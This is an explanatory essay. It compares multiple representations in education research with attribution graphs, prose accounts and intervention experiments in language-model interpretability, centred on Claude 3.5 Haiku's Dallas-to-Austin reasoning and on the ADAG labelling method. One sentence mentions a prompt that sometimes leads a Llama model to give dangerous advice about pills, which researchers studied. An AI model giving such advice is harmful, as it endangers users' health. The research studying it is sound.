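Showing related material at the same time also helps. An earlier meta-analysis by Ginns (2006), included in the review by Noetel and colleagues, found an advantage of 0.78 standard deviations. In the same analysis, the advantage of closeness in space or time was 0.78 when learners had to connect many elements, but only 0.28 when the material was simple. This difference would be expected if closeness helps with matching, since complex material requires more matches.

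A designer can also replace written text with speech, so that learners can look at the picture while they listen. Two meta-analyses of this change found quite different average effect sizes, 0.72 (Ginns, 2005) and 0.38 (Reinwein, 2012). Because estimates for one design choice can differ this much, it would be unwise to treat 0.63 as an exact forecast for a new textbook.

Matching colours and labels can connect displays that have to stay apart. The designer of the car screen could draw the first five seconds in red on both graphs and the rest in blue. Students would no longer pair the steepest part of the distance line with the climbing part of the velocity line, because they would be different colours. Noetel and colleagues list signalling (cues that direct attention) among the design choices with the largest benefits. But signalling also includes circling a key point or telling students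 that something is important, which helps them pick out a part of one display without showing what it matches in another. The average benefit of signalling may therefore be a poor guide to the benefit of matching colours.

Cues may also work less well when the display moves. *The more total cognitive load is reduced by cues, the better retention* reports an earlier meta-analysis by Xie and colleagues in which cues improved learning from static material but had no significant effect with moving material. Perhaps movement draws the eye enough that a change of colour adds little. If so, letting students pause an animation might help them connect it with a graph more than colour would.

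Seufert worries that highlighting will make learners focus on surface features rather than meaning. In her material on iron and vitamin C, a designer could print Fe³⁺ in the text and Cu²⁺ in the diagram in the same green. Students would then pair them correctly, but might not learn that both gain electrons. Writing "gains electrons" beside each ion would show students both that the two correspond and why.

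### Why dynamic linking can leave a reader passive

Dynamic linking goes further than colours and labels because it can show a student many correct matches in a short time. But the program works out each match, so the student can watch hundreds of them without working any out.

Suppose a student moves a slider that raises the car's acceleration from 2 to 3 metres per second squared. At five seconds, the distance line rises from 25 metres to 37.5, and the velocity line rises from 10 metres per second to 15. The program has drawn both graphs correctly, but because both values went up by half, they appear to confirm a student's mistaken belief that height on one graph corresponds to height on the other. This change can't reveal that the velocity line's height really corresponds to the distance line's slope.

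A different change would expose the mistake. If the student moves the car's starting point forward by 10 metres, the whole distance line moves up by 10 and the velocity line stays where it was, so the height of one line can't correspond to the height of the other. But a student who doesn't already suspect the mistake has no reason to try that change, or to think about why the velocity line didn't move. A teacher could choose the change and ask the student to predict the result before letting them move the slider.

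Van der Meij and de Jong (2006) tested linking directly, with 72 vocational students and the simulation about moments. One group had separate displays without links, another had the same displays with links, and a third had linked displays combined in one picture. The third group learned most overall, while links between separate displays brought no clear advantage. Students with separate displays may have been unable to watch two things change at once. Combining the displays would solve that problem, but it also changes the layout, so the third group's better results can't be attributed to the links alone.

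Linking can still be useful despite this experiment's result, because it saves students from plotting a new graph for every value and gives them time to ask what the graphs have in common. Whether they use the time that way probably depends on the lesson's other tasks. In a program like DEMIST, which can show the table row for a point on a graph, a designer could ask students to find the row themselves first.

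### Asking learners to make the match

In *The active integration of information during learning with dynamic and interactive visualisations*, Bodemer, Ploetzner and colleagues (2004) had students drag pieces of text or symbols to the matching parts of a picture before exploring a moving version of it. They reported that students learned better this way, including with material on statistics.

Assembling a diagram by placing its labels takes more effort than reading one already labelled, but it makes mistakes visible. A student who puts the label "10 metres per second" on the height of the distance line reveals a misunderstanding that reading might have hidden. A program can then reject the label, and the student has to find out why. However, students can also get through such a task by trial and error, and with five labels and five places, anyone who has placed four correctly can place the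 last by elimination. An assembly task should therefore have more labels than places, or require students to explain their choices.

Berthold, Eysink and Renkl (2009), in *Assisting self-explanation prompts are more effective than open prompts*, tested prompts for learners to explain why a step is correct. They gave 62 students worked examples in probability that used several representations. One group answered open questions, another filled in gaps in explanations before moving on to open questions, and a control group had no prompts.

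For the bag of balls, an open prompt would be "Why is the second fraction 1/4?" A prompt with gaps might be "After the first red ball has gone, there are ___ balls left, and ___ of them is red." The student has to look at the tree to fill the gaps, and the completed sentence gives them the start of an explanation for the equation.

Both kinds of prompt improved students' problem solving, but the kind that began with gaps was particularly good for understanding. The researchers attributed this to better explanations, because students given these prompts more often gave the reason behind a principle. An open question alerts students to something that needs explaining, but gives little help to those who can't see the connection.

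A prompt can also be too general about which displays to compare. Van der Meij and de Jong (2011) added prompts to their simulation about moments. Students did better when the prompts asked them to relate particular representations than when the prompts asked for general explanations. This supports the idea that linked displays need a task to go with them, such as explaining why one line moved and another didn't, which students can't do just by watching.

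### Hints and prior knowledge

Seufert tested two kinds of hint with her six displays about iron and vitamin C. One group of students received direct hints that pointed out a match between displays, such as "The exchange of electrons is visible in both displays". A second group received indirect hints, which were questions that left students to find the matches themselves, such as "Are there corresponding processes in both displays and where are the differences?" A third group received no hints. She also divided the 86 students into low, medium and high groups by their scores on a test of prior knowledge.

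Both direct and indirect hints clearly improved comprehension, but only for students with medium knowledge. Students with high knowledge understood the material equally well without hints, though direct hints helped them remember it. Among students with low knowledge, neither kind of hint reliably improved comprehension, and those given indirect hints remembered significantly less than those given none.

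A hint about electrons helps only students who can find the electrons in each display. A student who doesn't know what "Fe³⁺" means has more to read but can't use the hint, and an indirect hint also adds a question the student can't answer. Such students probably need to understand each display on its own first. Seufert suggests giving them more information about the concepts before helping them match elements across displays.

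The pattern is plausible, but the groups were very small. Her statistics show that 68 students had hints, which leaves 18 without, or about six at each level of knowledge. If the students were split that evenly, direct hints raised comprehension among those with medium knowledge by about 1.4 standard deviations, with an interval from roughly 0.3 to 2.5. The experiment is reasonable evidence that hints can help these students, but not that hints help more than a better layout would.

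Noetel and colleagues give the example of a brain scan with labels on each region, which junior doctors may find clearer but senior doctors may find distracting. Seufert's most knowledgeable students did not have this problem, but they were psychology and education students who had scored an average of 33.5 out of 50, so they were hardly experts in biochemistry.

### Practice and drawing

Hints and prompts help learners while they are matching one representation to another, and practice should make later matches faster. Rau, Aleven and colleagues (2012), in *Sense Making Alone Doesn't Do It*, worked with nearly 600 pupils who were learning fractions from several kinds of picture, such as circles and number lines. Some problems helped the pupils understand why two pictures showed the same fraction, and others gave them practice in recognising matches quickly. Pupils given both kinds of problem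 learned most, and neither kind was enough alone.

A plausible reason is that practice without understanding teaches shortcuts. A pupil who has sorted many pictures of ¾ may look for three shaded pieces, and so reject a circle with six of its eight pieces shaded. Another pupil may understand why 6/8 equals ¾ but have to count the pieces every time, which leaves less attention for the rest of the problem. The experiment was about pictures of fractions, so it doesn't show how much practice a reader would need with displays that are less alike, such as a graph and a paragraph.

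Drawing requires learners to produce one of the representations themselves. Hahn and Klein (2025), in *The impact of multiple representations on students' understanding of vector field concepts*, added sketching to undergraduate physics classes. A vector field gives every point in space an arrow, as a weather map does for wind. Suppose a formula gives each point a vertical arrow whose length equals the point's distance to the right of a central line. A student who draws this field must make the arrow 2 centimetres to the right twice as long as the arrow at 1 centimetre. The student must also work out that the arrows on the left point down, because the distance there is negative. Someone who only reads the formula can overlook this.

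Students who sketched scored 0.35 on the researchers' index of improvement, and a group given traditional tasks scored 0.13. The index measures each group's own progress, so it isn't comparable with the values of g above. The sketching group also used an interactive tool for displaying fields, which may have produced some or all of the difference.

Hahn and Klein's students improved more than the other group, even though they reported a higher cognitive load (the burden on working memory), including the part that comes from how a task is presented. Reducing effort is therefore not always the right aim. Putting text beside a picture saves effort that teaches nothing, but deciding how to draw an arrow is part of learning what the formula means.

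### How many representations to use

Ainsworth advises using the fewest representations that will meet the teaching goal, which permits a third display if it does something the others don't. Rexigel and colleagues' finding that students did slightly better with more than two representations therefore doesn't necessarily contradict her advice. An average over many studies can't show how many of the extra displays met this condition.

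Rexigel and colleagues found that students with more than two representations had a lower cognitive load (g = 0.324) and did not take notably longer. This is a greater challenge to the reason behind the rule, which is that every added display gives learners more to master. An added display can evidently make the others easier to understand. For example, a student who struggles with the velocity graph may find the screen less tiring when it also includes the animation.

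However, the researchers in these studies presumably chose extra displays they expected to help, and some also helped students use them. A lecturer who adds a third chart to a slide just to fill space may do neither. Ainsworth's rule guards against such additions. For example, it would have removed the archery target from the mixed pair in CENTS, because the numerical display made it unnecessary.

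There is no sign of an ideal number of representation types in mathematics either. In the meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues, students with two types outperformed those with one by 0.169, students with three did so by 0.609, and students with four by 0.064. These differences, including the apparent peak at three, were no longer significant once Liu and colleagues adjusted for the number of moderators they had tested. The figure for four types comes from only two studies, and its interval, from −0.540 to 0.667, includes the figures for two and three.

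Ainsworth's rule is also hard to prove wrong. If a third display helps, a defender can say that it served the teaching goal, and if it doesn't, that it was unnecessary. To test the rule fairly, a designer has to say in advance which question the extra display should help students answer.

If students need to answer a question such as "What is the acceleration at three seconds?", the screen should show the car's acceleration graph. If the goal is for them to see that acceleration is the slope of the velocity line, the same graph lets them read off the acceleration without using the slope. The designer should then hide the graph until students have worked out the slope themselves, and show it afterwards so they can check their answer.

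## What an attribution graph, a prose account and an intervention result each show

The displays on the car screen all come from one equation, but researchers produce the three forms of explanation for a language model in separate steps. They compute the graph, write the prose and run the interventions, and they can make a mistake at any step. Following one prompt through all three forms makes it easier to see what each contributes.

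Anthropic published two papers on attribution graphs in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to compute the graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model from October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether Haiku got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training text.

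### The paths from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues sorted the features in the graph into supernodes, with these main links between them.

| From | To | What the link suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas", with some help from "state" | "Texas" | The city leads to its state |
| "capital" | "say a capital" | The word in the prompt leads to answers that are capitals |
| "Texas" and "say a capital" | "say Austin" and the output "Austin" | The state and the kind of answer together pick out one city |
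| "Dallas" | "say Austin" | A shortcut leads from the city to the answer without Texas |

The "capital" features respond to that word in the prompt, while the "say a capital" features push the model towards naming a capital. Austin is favoured because it is both related to Texas and a capital, while many other answers are only one or the other.

The graph therefore contains both rival explanations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku reasons in two steps on this prompt and uses a shortcut in parallel.

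### How researchers build the graph

Each layer of a model like Haiku combines attention with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. An MLP consists of neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLPs from 30 million features, about 235 of which are active at a token on average. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model, the stand-in mentioned in the first section.

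The replacement is far from a perfect match for the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement for a smaller research model on passages where that model had predicted the next token correctly but without great confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the model's in only half of them. To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the replacement by adding the difference between its values and the original model's at each point. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. The researchers also fix attention at the values it had when the original model processed the prompt.

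After these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the original model's output for that prompt. The match is unsurprising, because the researchers added the missing part themselves. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected replacement to an approximation of a curve near one point. The tangent to the car's distance curve at five seconds gives the right distance at that moment, 25 metres. But it gives 35 metres at six seconds, when the car has gone 36, and 75 metres at ten seconds, when the car has gone 100. Similarly, the corrected replacement may respond quite differently from Haiku once someone changes its activity.

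With attention fixed, a feature's influence on a later feature is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight. The influences on a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold. Here is an example with invented numbers for a "say Austin" feature.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
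| "say a capital" | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| "Dallas" | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |

Even a short prompt can produce millions of such links, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They express each influence on a node as a share of the node's total input, and multiply the shares along a path to get its strength. In the example, "Texas" supplies 3/6 of the input to "say Austin". If "Dallas" supplies 80 per cent of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The shortcut has a strength of 1/6, or about 0.17. The researchers then add up the strengths of all the paths from each node to the output and keep the nodes that account for roughly 80 per cent of the total. They ignore the sign of each influence, so a feature that strongly suppresses the answer can score as highly as one that promotes it.

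Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, but hundreds can remain, so Ameisen and colleagues group them by hand. They may group features that respond to similar text or have similar effects or connections, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. In a graph for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers group these features because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. For a prompt about electronics, the same grouping might hide an important difference.

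### What the graph leaves out

The model produces its answer at the end of the prompt, so attention has to carry information about Dallas there from the "Dallas" token. The attribution graph shows what information arrived, but not why attention moved it.

Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that mark the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. They describe some graphs with this problem as "essentially useless". The problem is less serious for the Dallas graph, because its features show a plausible way for the model to get from a city to a capital, which is the step that needs explaining.

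Error nodes leave another gap in an attribution graph because they influence other nodes but have no inputs to trace. When Haiku refused a deliberately misspelled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the misspelled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what triggered the refusal.

The graph also shows only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names switch off. If recognising Dallas switched one off, that step would be missing from the graph even if Haiku could not have answered without it.

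The supernode diagram leaves out still more, because Ameisen and colleagues often drop features that are necessary but uninteresting. They did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the remaining supernodes explain.

A graph also describes only one prompt, and a prompt about a different city may involve different features. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares prompts such as those about Dallas and Oakland, and reports that 64 per cent of early-layer features transferred when the names changed. Later-layer features that promoted a particular answer were more specialised.

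### Influences and functions

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that a full explanation should be a computational graph, meaning an algorithm that someone could run to get the model's output. They object that even an attribution graph with nothing missing falls short of this, because nobody can run it without the original model. It records how strongly one node influenced another on one prompt, but not the function that computes a node's activity from its inputs.

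Two different functions can produce the same attribution graph. Suppose "Texas" has an activation of 2, "say a capital" has 3, and "say Austin" has 6. The model might get 6 by multiplying the two inputs (2 × 3) or by adding them with different weights (1.5 × 2 + 1 × 3). If an attribution method splits the result of a multiplication equally between the inputs, each input has an influence of 3 under either rule, and the graphs are identical. The two rules give different activations for "say Austin" when "Texas" changes.

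| Activation of "Texas" | "say Austin" if the inputs multiply | "say Austin" if the inputs add |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (original) | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 9 |

Without "Texas", "say Austin" loses all of its activity under the multiplying rule but only half under the adding rule. Anthropic's replacement model always adds influences before applying a threshold. The researchers built that rule into the model, so it is not evidence that Haiku's own MLPs combine a state and a kind of answer by adding.

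The estimated influences can also be misleading, because many methods calculate them from the effect of a very small change. If attention already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change to an earlier feature hardly shifts that weight. The estimated influence is then near zero, even though removing the feature altogether might shift the weight a great deal.

Bushnaq and colleagues split up a small language model's parameters, the numbers that training fixes, rather than its activity. The parts add up to the original parameters, and they were trained so that any combination of those a prompt doesn't need can be removed with little effect. The researchers say that the attribution graphs they drew between these parts have the same limitation, but they still consider such graphs useful as a basic picture of how information flows. That seems right for the Dallas case. Given the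 objection, "Texas" is still a likely step, but nobody can use the graph to predict what Haiku would do if "Texas" were half as active.

### Graphs from later methods

Other researchers have since changed most of the stages in building a graph. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the MLP neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of learned features. They simplified the model only when calculating influences, and tested the result on the original model. Because the neurons are part of the model itself, the graph needs no error nodes to account for reconstruction errors.

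In a test on a related Llama model, the researchers looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". When they kept about 200 neurons and replaced the activity of the rest with averages, the behaviour was almost fully preserved. Replacing the activity of those 200 with averages almost abolished it. For prompts about cities, states and capitals, they found small sets of neurons that the model uses to get from a city to its state, and altering these neurons could change the answer.

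This is surprising because Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did substantially worse than learned features. But the two groups used different models, measures and ways of calculating influence. Ameisen and colleagues scored how easy the units were to interpret and how much of the graph they explained, while Arora and colleagues counted how few units were enough to produce a behaviour. The two-step route appeared with both kinds of unit, so it is less likely to be an artefact of learned features.

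Grouping neurons can also be automated. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm that groups neurons if the same words in the prompt drive them and they promote the same answers, and other language models write the labels. The algorithm avoids mixing neurons that promote an answer with neurons that suppress it, because their effects could cancel out when the whole group is changed at once. People still choose the number of groups, so the groups may not be the only natural ones.

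Methods for explaining attention are developing more slowly. Ameisen and colleagues suggested explaining it through pairs of features, one at the token that receives information and one at the token that supplies it. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, Kamath and others have since extended attribution graphs to attention layers. This could explain why information about Dallas reaches the end of the prompt, but it would still show influences rather than functions.

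### What the prose account adds and drops

A prose account presents the Dallas graph as a chain in which Haiku gets Texas from Dallas, then combines Texas with "capital" to get Austin. The reader learns what each box means and the order of the steps.

Writers usually achieve this by leaving things out. The introduction to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* sums up the case as "two-hop" reasoning that Haiku performs "in its head". The shortcut appears only in the full discussion, so someone who reads just the introduction will think that Texas is the only route. Even the fuller statement, that the two routes coexist, doesn't show how strong each one is, and it would be just as true if the invented strengths of 0.4 and 0.17 were swapped.

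The method can also make the order of steps look simpler than it is. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark using a separate set of features for each layer, they found "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers. Their usual method merges such repeated steps, so the graph no longer showed this reinforcement. If something similar happens between Dallas and Texas, "first Dallas, then Texas" would leave out how the two features reinforce each other.

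Small changes of wording can also change what is being claimed. Lindsey and colleagues write that the graph shows the replacement model performing multi-step reasoning. If a journalist drops the word "replacement", the finding becomes a claim about Haiku, the model it stands in for, and that claim needs other evidence.

But prose can include information that the boxes and arrows of a diagram like the Dallas graph can't show. Lindsey and colleagues explain that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes.

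### What the interventions test

To test whether Haiku itself works as the graph suggests, Lindsey and colleagues changed the activity of whole supernodes. They suppressed a supernode by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and Haiku names other state capitals |
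| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Haiku gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

The "California" features came from a second graph, for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues made similar swaps with places that are not American states, and some of these needed a stronger intervention. They suggest that features for these places fit less naturally into a mechanism for states.

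What a swap can show depends on how strongly the experimenter activates the replacement. Suppose the route through Texas normally adds 6 to the model's score for "Austin" and the shortcut adds 2. An experimenter switches off "Texas" and activates "California" at its ordinary strength. "Austin" now scores 2 and "Sacramento" scores 6, so the answer changes. If instead the Texas route adds only 2 and the shortcut adds 6, the same swap leaves "Austin" ahead by 6 to 2. Activating "California" at four times its ordinary strength raises "Sacramento" to 8, and the answer changes.

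A strong swap can therefore succeed even when most of the support for "Austin" normally comes from the shortcut. The weakest swap that works would be more informative. If the effects simply scale and add, its strength would be just over a third of the ordinary level in the first case and just over three times that level in the second. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose their strengths by trial and often activated features well beyond their usual level. They suspect this is necessary because their interventions capture each mechanism only partly. If only a strong swap works, then, the shortcut could be strong, or the "California" group could be missing some features.

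An intervention also tests only the place where the experimenter makes it. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave the Dallas prompt to Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model. Their "lens" turns the activity at one token and layer into the words it most suggests. At the Dallas token, they removed the activity pointing towards "Texas" and added four times as much pointing towards "California". The model had given "Austin" a probability of 92 per cent but now gave "Sacramento" 89 per cent. Across many similar questions, swaps at the city's own token redirected the answer 92 to 98 per cent of the time. The lens could also read the state at the end of the prompt, but the model did not use it there.

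The result of an intervention also depends on the layer. In a prompt where Gemma gives capitals for countries, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the activity at "Russia" with activity from the same prompt about Japan. This changed the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo" at layers up to 21, but not from layer 22 onwards, because later token positions already held the information they needed about the country. An experimenter who tried only layer 25 might conclude that the country made no difference.

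A failed intervention can be just as misleading. When the task was to give a word's opposite or its French translation, lens-based swaps worked at most 7 per cent of the time. Copying all the activity at the word from another prompt worked at least 80 per cent of the time, so the information was there but the lens-based swaps did not capture it.

### Reading the three forms together

A reader with a particular question can use the table below to decide which form to consult.

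| Question | Attribution graph | Prose account | Intervention result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which steps might connect Dallas with Austin? | Shows many candidates | Names the main ones | Covers only the groups someone changed |
| In what order do they come? | Partly, from layers and links | States an order, perhaps too neat | Partly, from which groups weaken when another is suppressed |
| How strong is the shortcut? | Gives an estimate for the replacement model | Seldom says | Can help if the experimenter varies the strength |
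| Does the model itself depend on "Texas"? | Suggests it | Can only report it | Tests it at the chosen place and strength |
| Why did attention move the information? | Does not show this in its original form | Only if researchers studied it separately | Cannot show this if attention is held fixed |
| What if "Texas" were half as active? | Cannot say | Cannot say | Shows it if someone tries that level |
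| Does the same thing happen with other cities? | Covers one prompt | May sound more general than the evidence | Covers only the prompts tested |

If the research on students carries over, the three forms can also serve each of Ainsworth's functions. They complement each other because they suit different purposes. Someone who wants to know whether Haiku's answer changes when "Texas" does can look at the intervention result and ignore the graph. Someone designing a new experiment needs the graph, because it lists candidates to test that the prose leaves out.

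Each form can also correct a misreading of another. The graph's link from "Dallas" to "say Austin" would stop a reader of the prose from thinking that Texas is the only route. When "Dallas" is suppressed, Haiku names other cities, but they are still state capitals because the path through "capital" doesn't start from "Dallas". Seeing that path in the graph would help a reader avoid concluding that Haiku had lost the fact that Austin is a capital. Conversely, the swap to Sacramento is evidence against the idea that Haiku has only memorised a sentence about Dallas.

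Some questions arise only when a reader compares the forms, which is an example of the constructing function. Suppose the graph gives the shortcut less than half the strength of the route through Texas, as in the invented example, but a swap works only at three times ordinary strength. The replacement model may have underestimated the shortcut, or the researchers may have left important features out of the group. A reader who saw only the graph would have no reason to doubt the estimate, and one who saw only the swap result would think it a success.

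### Why agreement can be weaker than it looks

In the Anthropic papers, the graph, the prose and the interventions all point to Texas, but they rely on the same grouping of features, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The researchers chose a group of features from the graph, called it "Texas", used that name in the prose, and changed that same group in the interventions. If some of the features actually stand for Austin, suppressing the group will still make "Austin" less likely, and all three forms will still agree.

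Treating the three forms as independent can greatly overstate the evidence for an account. Suppose a reader initially thinks the two-step account is as likely to be true as false, and that the graph, the prose and the intervention result would each support it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 30 per cent of the time if it were false. If the three were independent, each would triple the odds, giving 27 to 1, or a probability of about 96 per cent. But prose written from the graph will agree with the graph whether or not the account is true, so it adds no evidence, and the odds fall to 9 to 1. If the interventions would also succeed 60 per cent of the time with a false account, because they share groups with the graph, they multiply the odds by only 1.5. The odds are then 4.5 to 1, or a probability of about 82 per cent.

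The way the researchers intervene adds to the overlap. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention fixed during their interventions, as they do when they compute the graph. They point out that a direct link in the graph is then "nearly forced to be confirmed". If the graph links "Dallas" directly to "Texas", suppressing "Dallas" will weaken "Texas" almost automatically. The intervention therefore tests the graph mainly through its effects further along, on "say Austin" and on the answer. The researchers also usually try intervening at several layers and report the one with the largest effect.

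It is unclear how well the replacement model predicts such distant effects. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing it from the real model. But when they disturbed the replacement and the original in the same way, the two diverged over successive layers. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a model that also takes images, but its interventions are all on the replacement. Agreement between the graph and those interventions is even weaker evidence about the original model.

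Lindsey and colleagues named and grouped the features before they measured the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to suit the results. They also give most weight to changes in Haiku's answers, which don't depend on how anyone has labelled the features. The Sacramento result is one such change, and it is hard to dismiss because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state whose features they had inserted.

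The intervention result doesn't rule out that the "California" group contains features that stand for Sacramento, in which case the swap could produce that answer without a second step. Researchers could check by making the same swap with a prompt about the largest city in the state containing Dallas (Houston). The answer should become Los Angeles if the features stand for California, but if it becomes Sacramento, the label is wrong.

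The experiment by Zahedi and colleagues provides some evidence that doesn't rely on the graph's groups. Their lens produced the word "Texas" at the Dallas token without anyone sorting features or choosing a label, and swapping it there changed the answer as the two-step account predicts. The evidence isn't fully independent, because they took the example from research on attribution graphs and so already knew which word to look for. They also studied Gemma, and finding a route through Texas in that model doesn't prove that Haiku has the same one.

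## Presenting graph, prose and interventions so that readers can connect them

Readers connect the graph, prose and interventions in the Dallas explanation mainly through labels, by taking "Texas" to mean the same group of features in each. A student can use the time axis in the same way to connect the two graphs of the car, matching the stretches that begin at five seconds. The time axis is much more reliable, because five seconds is the same moment on both graphs, while "Texas" is a label somebody chose after looking at some features, and it may not describe them accurately.

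A label can also fail if it changes within a paper. In their paper on the ADAG system, Arora and colleagues study a prompt that sometimes gets a Llama model to give dangerous advice about pills. They label one group of neurons "urgent medication reminders" in their results table and "medical pronouns" in their discussion, where they also suggest that it relates to following instructions in general. Readers can tell that these are the same group only from its number, C16.

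### How ADAG writes its labels

Labelling by hand is slow, so researchers are trying to automate it. ADAG (April 2026) is one attempt, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents another. People usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most and the next tokens it most directly promotes. Arora and colleagues think this evidence is too local. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight tokens before a neuron's position explained its activity well only in the first three layers. A neuron in a later layer may be active at the end of a prompt because of a city named near the start.

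ADAG therefore gives each neuron two profiles for each prompt. The input profile shows how much of the neuron's activity comes from each prompt token, and the output profile shows how much the neuron contributes to the score of each of the most likely next tokens. For example, a "Texas" neuron might get most of its activity from the token "Dallas" and contribute mainly to the score of "Austin".

The program then compares neurons in pairs. For each kind of profile, it calculates a similarity between −1 and 1 and counts anything negative as zero. It combines the two similarities, *a* and *b*, with the harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is low if either is low. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", with an input similarity of 0.9, but promote different answers, with an output similarity of 0.1. The ordinary average of these similarities would be 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18,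 so ADAG will probably put the neurons in different groups. If one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, the result is 0. ADAG averages these values over the prompts on which both neurons appear, and a clustering algorithm divides the neurons into groups.

When the method sorted neurons into 64 groups for a set of questions about state capitals, almost no pairs in the same group had opposite effects on every candidate answer. With three simpler clustering methods, between 10 and 23 per cent of pairs did.

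To describe a group, one language model (the explainer) reads the prompts with the most influential tokens highlighted and writes several candidate descriptions. A second model (the simulator) sees only one description and the unmarked prompts, and predicts the group's profile. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted profile and the real one. Here is an invented example with three tokens.

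| Token | Real influence on the group | Prediction from "mentions of Dallas" | Prediction from "the word state" |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| state | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Dallas | 9 | 10 | 2 |

The description "mentions of Dallas" gets a correlation above 0.99, and "the word state" gets −0.22. ADAG keeps the highest-scoring description. It does the same for the output profile, where the simulator predicts which answers the group promotes.

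### What the score leaves out

Arora and colleagues compared ADAG's descriptions with an expert's for eight groups that people had already picked out for the Dallas question. The expert saw the same examples as the explainer, and the simulator scored both sets of descriptions.

| Group | Inputs, automatic | Inputs, human | Outputs, automatic | Outputs, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
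| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| capital | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.828 | 0.792 |
| say a capital | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.727 | 0.518 |
| say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Average of all eight | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

On average, ADAG's automatic descriptions did as well as the expert's on inputs and clearly better on outputs. But the comparison favored ADAG, which kept the best of 20 attempts as judged by the same score used to compare them. Going from 5 attempts to 20 raised its scores substantially. An expert who could write 20 descriptions and keep the highest-scoring one would probably improve too.

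Even a fair win would be weak evidence about human readers, because the simulator is a language model and its task is to fill in numbers for tokens. A reader has to recognise a group when a sentence mentions it, distinguish it from the other groups and work out what should happen if someone suppresses it. Each description is scored separately, so the score does not penalise two groups for having nearly the same name. ADAG's groups for the capitals questions include "state name bias", "state name completions" and "small state names". All three could be accurate, but a reader who met "the features for state names" in a paragraph would still not know which box to look at.

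The labels on the diagram also have no score. ADAG uses a third language model to shorten the winning descriptions to a few words. This probably helps the reader, since the full descriptions can be hard to follow. The one behind the label "Iowa geography" mentions "Rapids" in relation to New York City, although Cedar Rapids is in Iowa.

A group can also have a good description but not fit the prose. ADAG produced a group labelled "Dallas Texas". When the researchers switched it off, the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 per cent, so the group clearly matters and the label seems apt. But the prose describes a step from Dallas to Texas, and a diagram that puts both in one box has no arrow for the reader to match to that step.

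### Testing a label with a swap

Birardi and Paulo judge labels by the results of acting on them. In probe prompting, a language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five new sentences around them. Fixed rules then sort the features by how they respond to these sentences. A feature is named after a word if its strongest response is to that word, and no other, in at least 80 per cent of the sentences. A feature that responds most strongly to small words such as "is" just before "Austin" is named "Say (Austin)". Readers who doubt a name can look up which threshold produced it, which they can't do with a description from a language model.

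*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (November 2025) describes the first version of the method, which had no interventions. The 2026 paper adds them. A swap from Indiana to Minnesota, for example, counts as a success if the model's continuation contains the first part of "Saint Paul". The table shows the labelled groups beside the matched random features.

| Question | Pairs | Success with labelled groups (%) | Success with random features (%) |
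|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8 | 0.7 |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7 | 7.6 |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9 | 1.1 |

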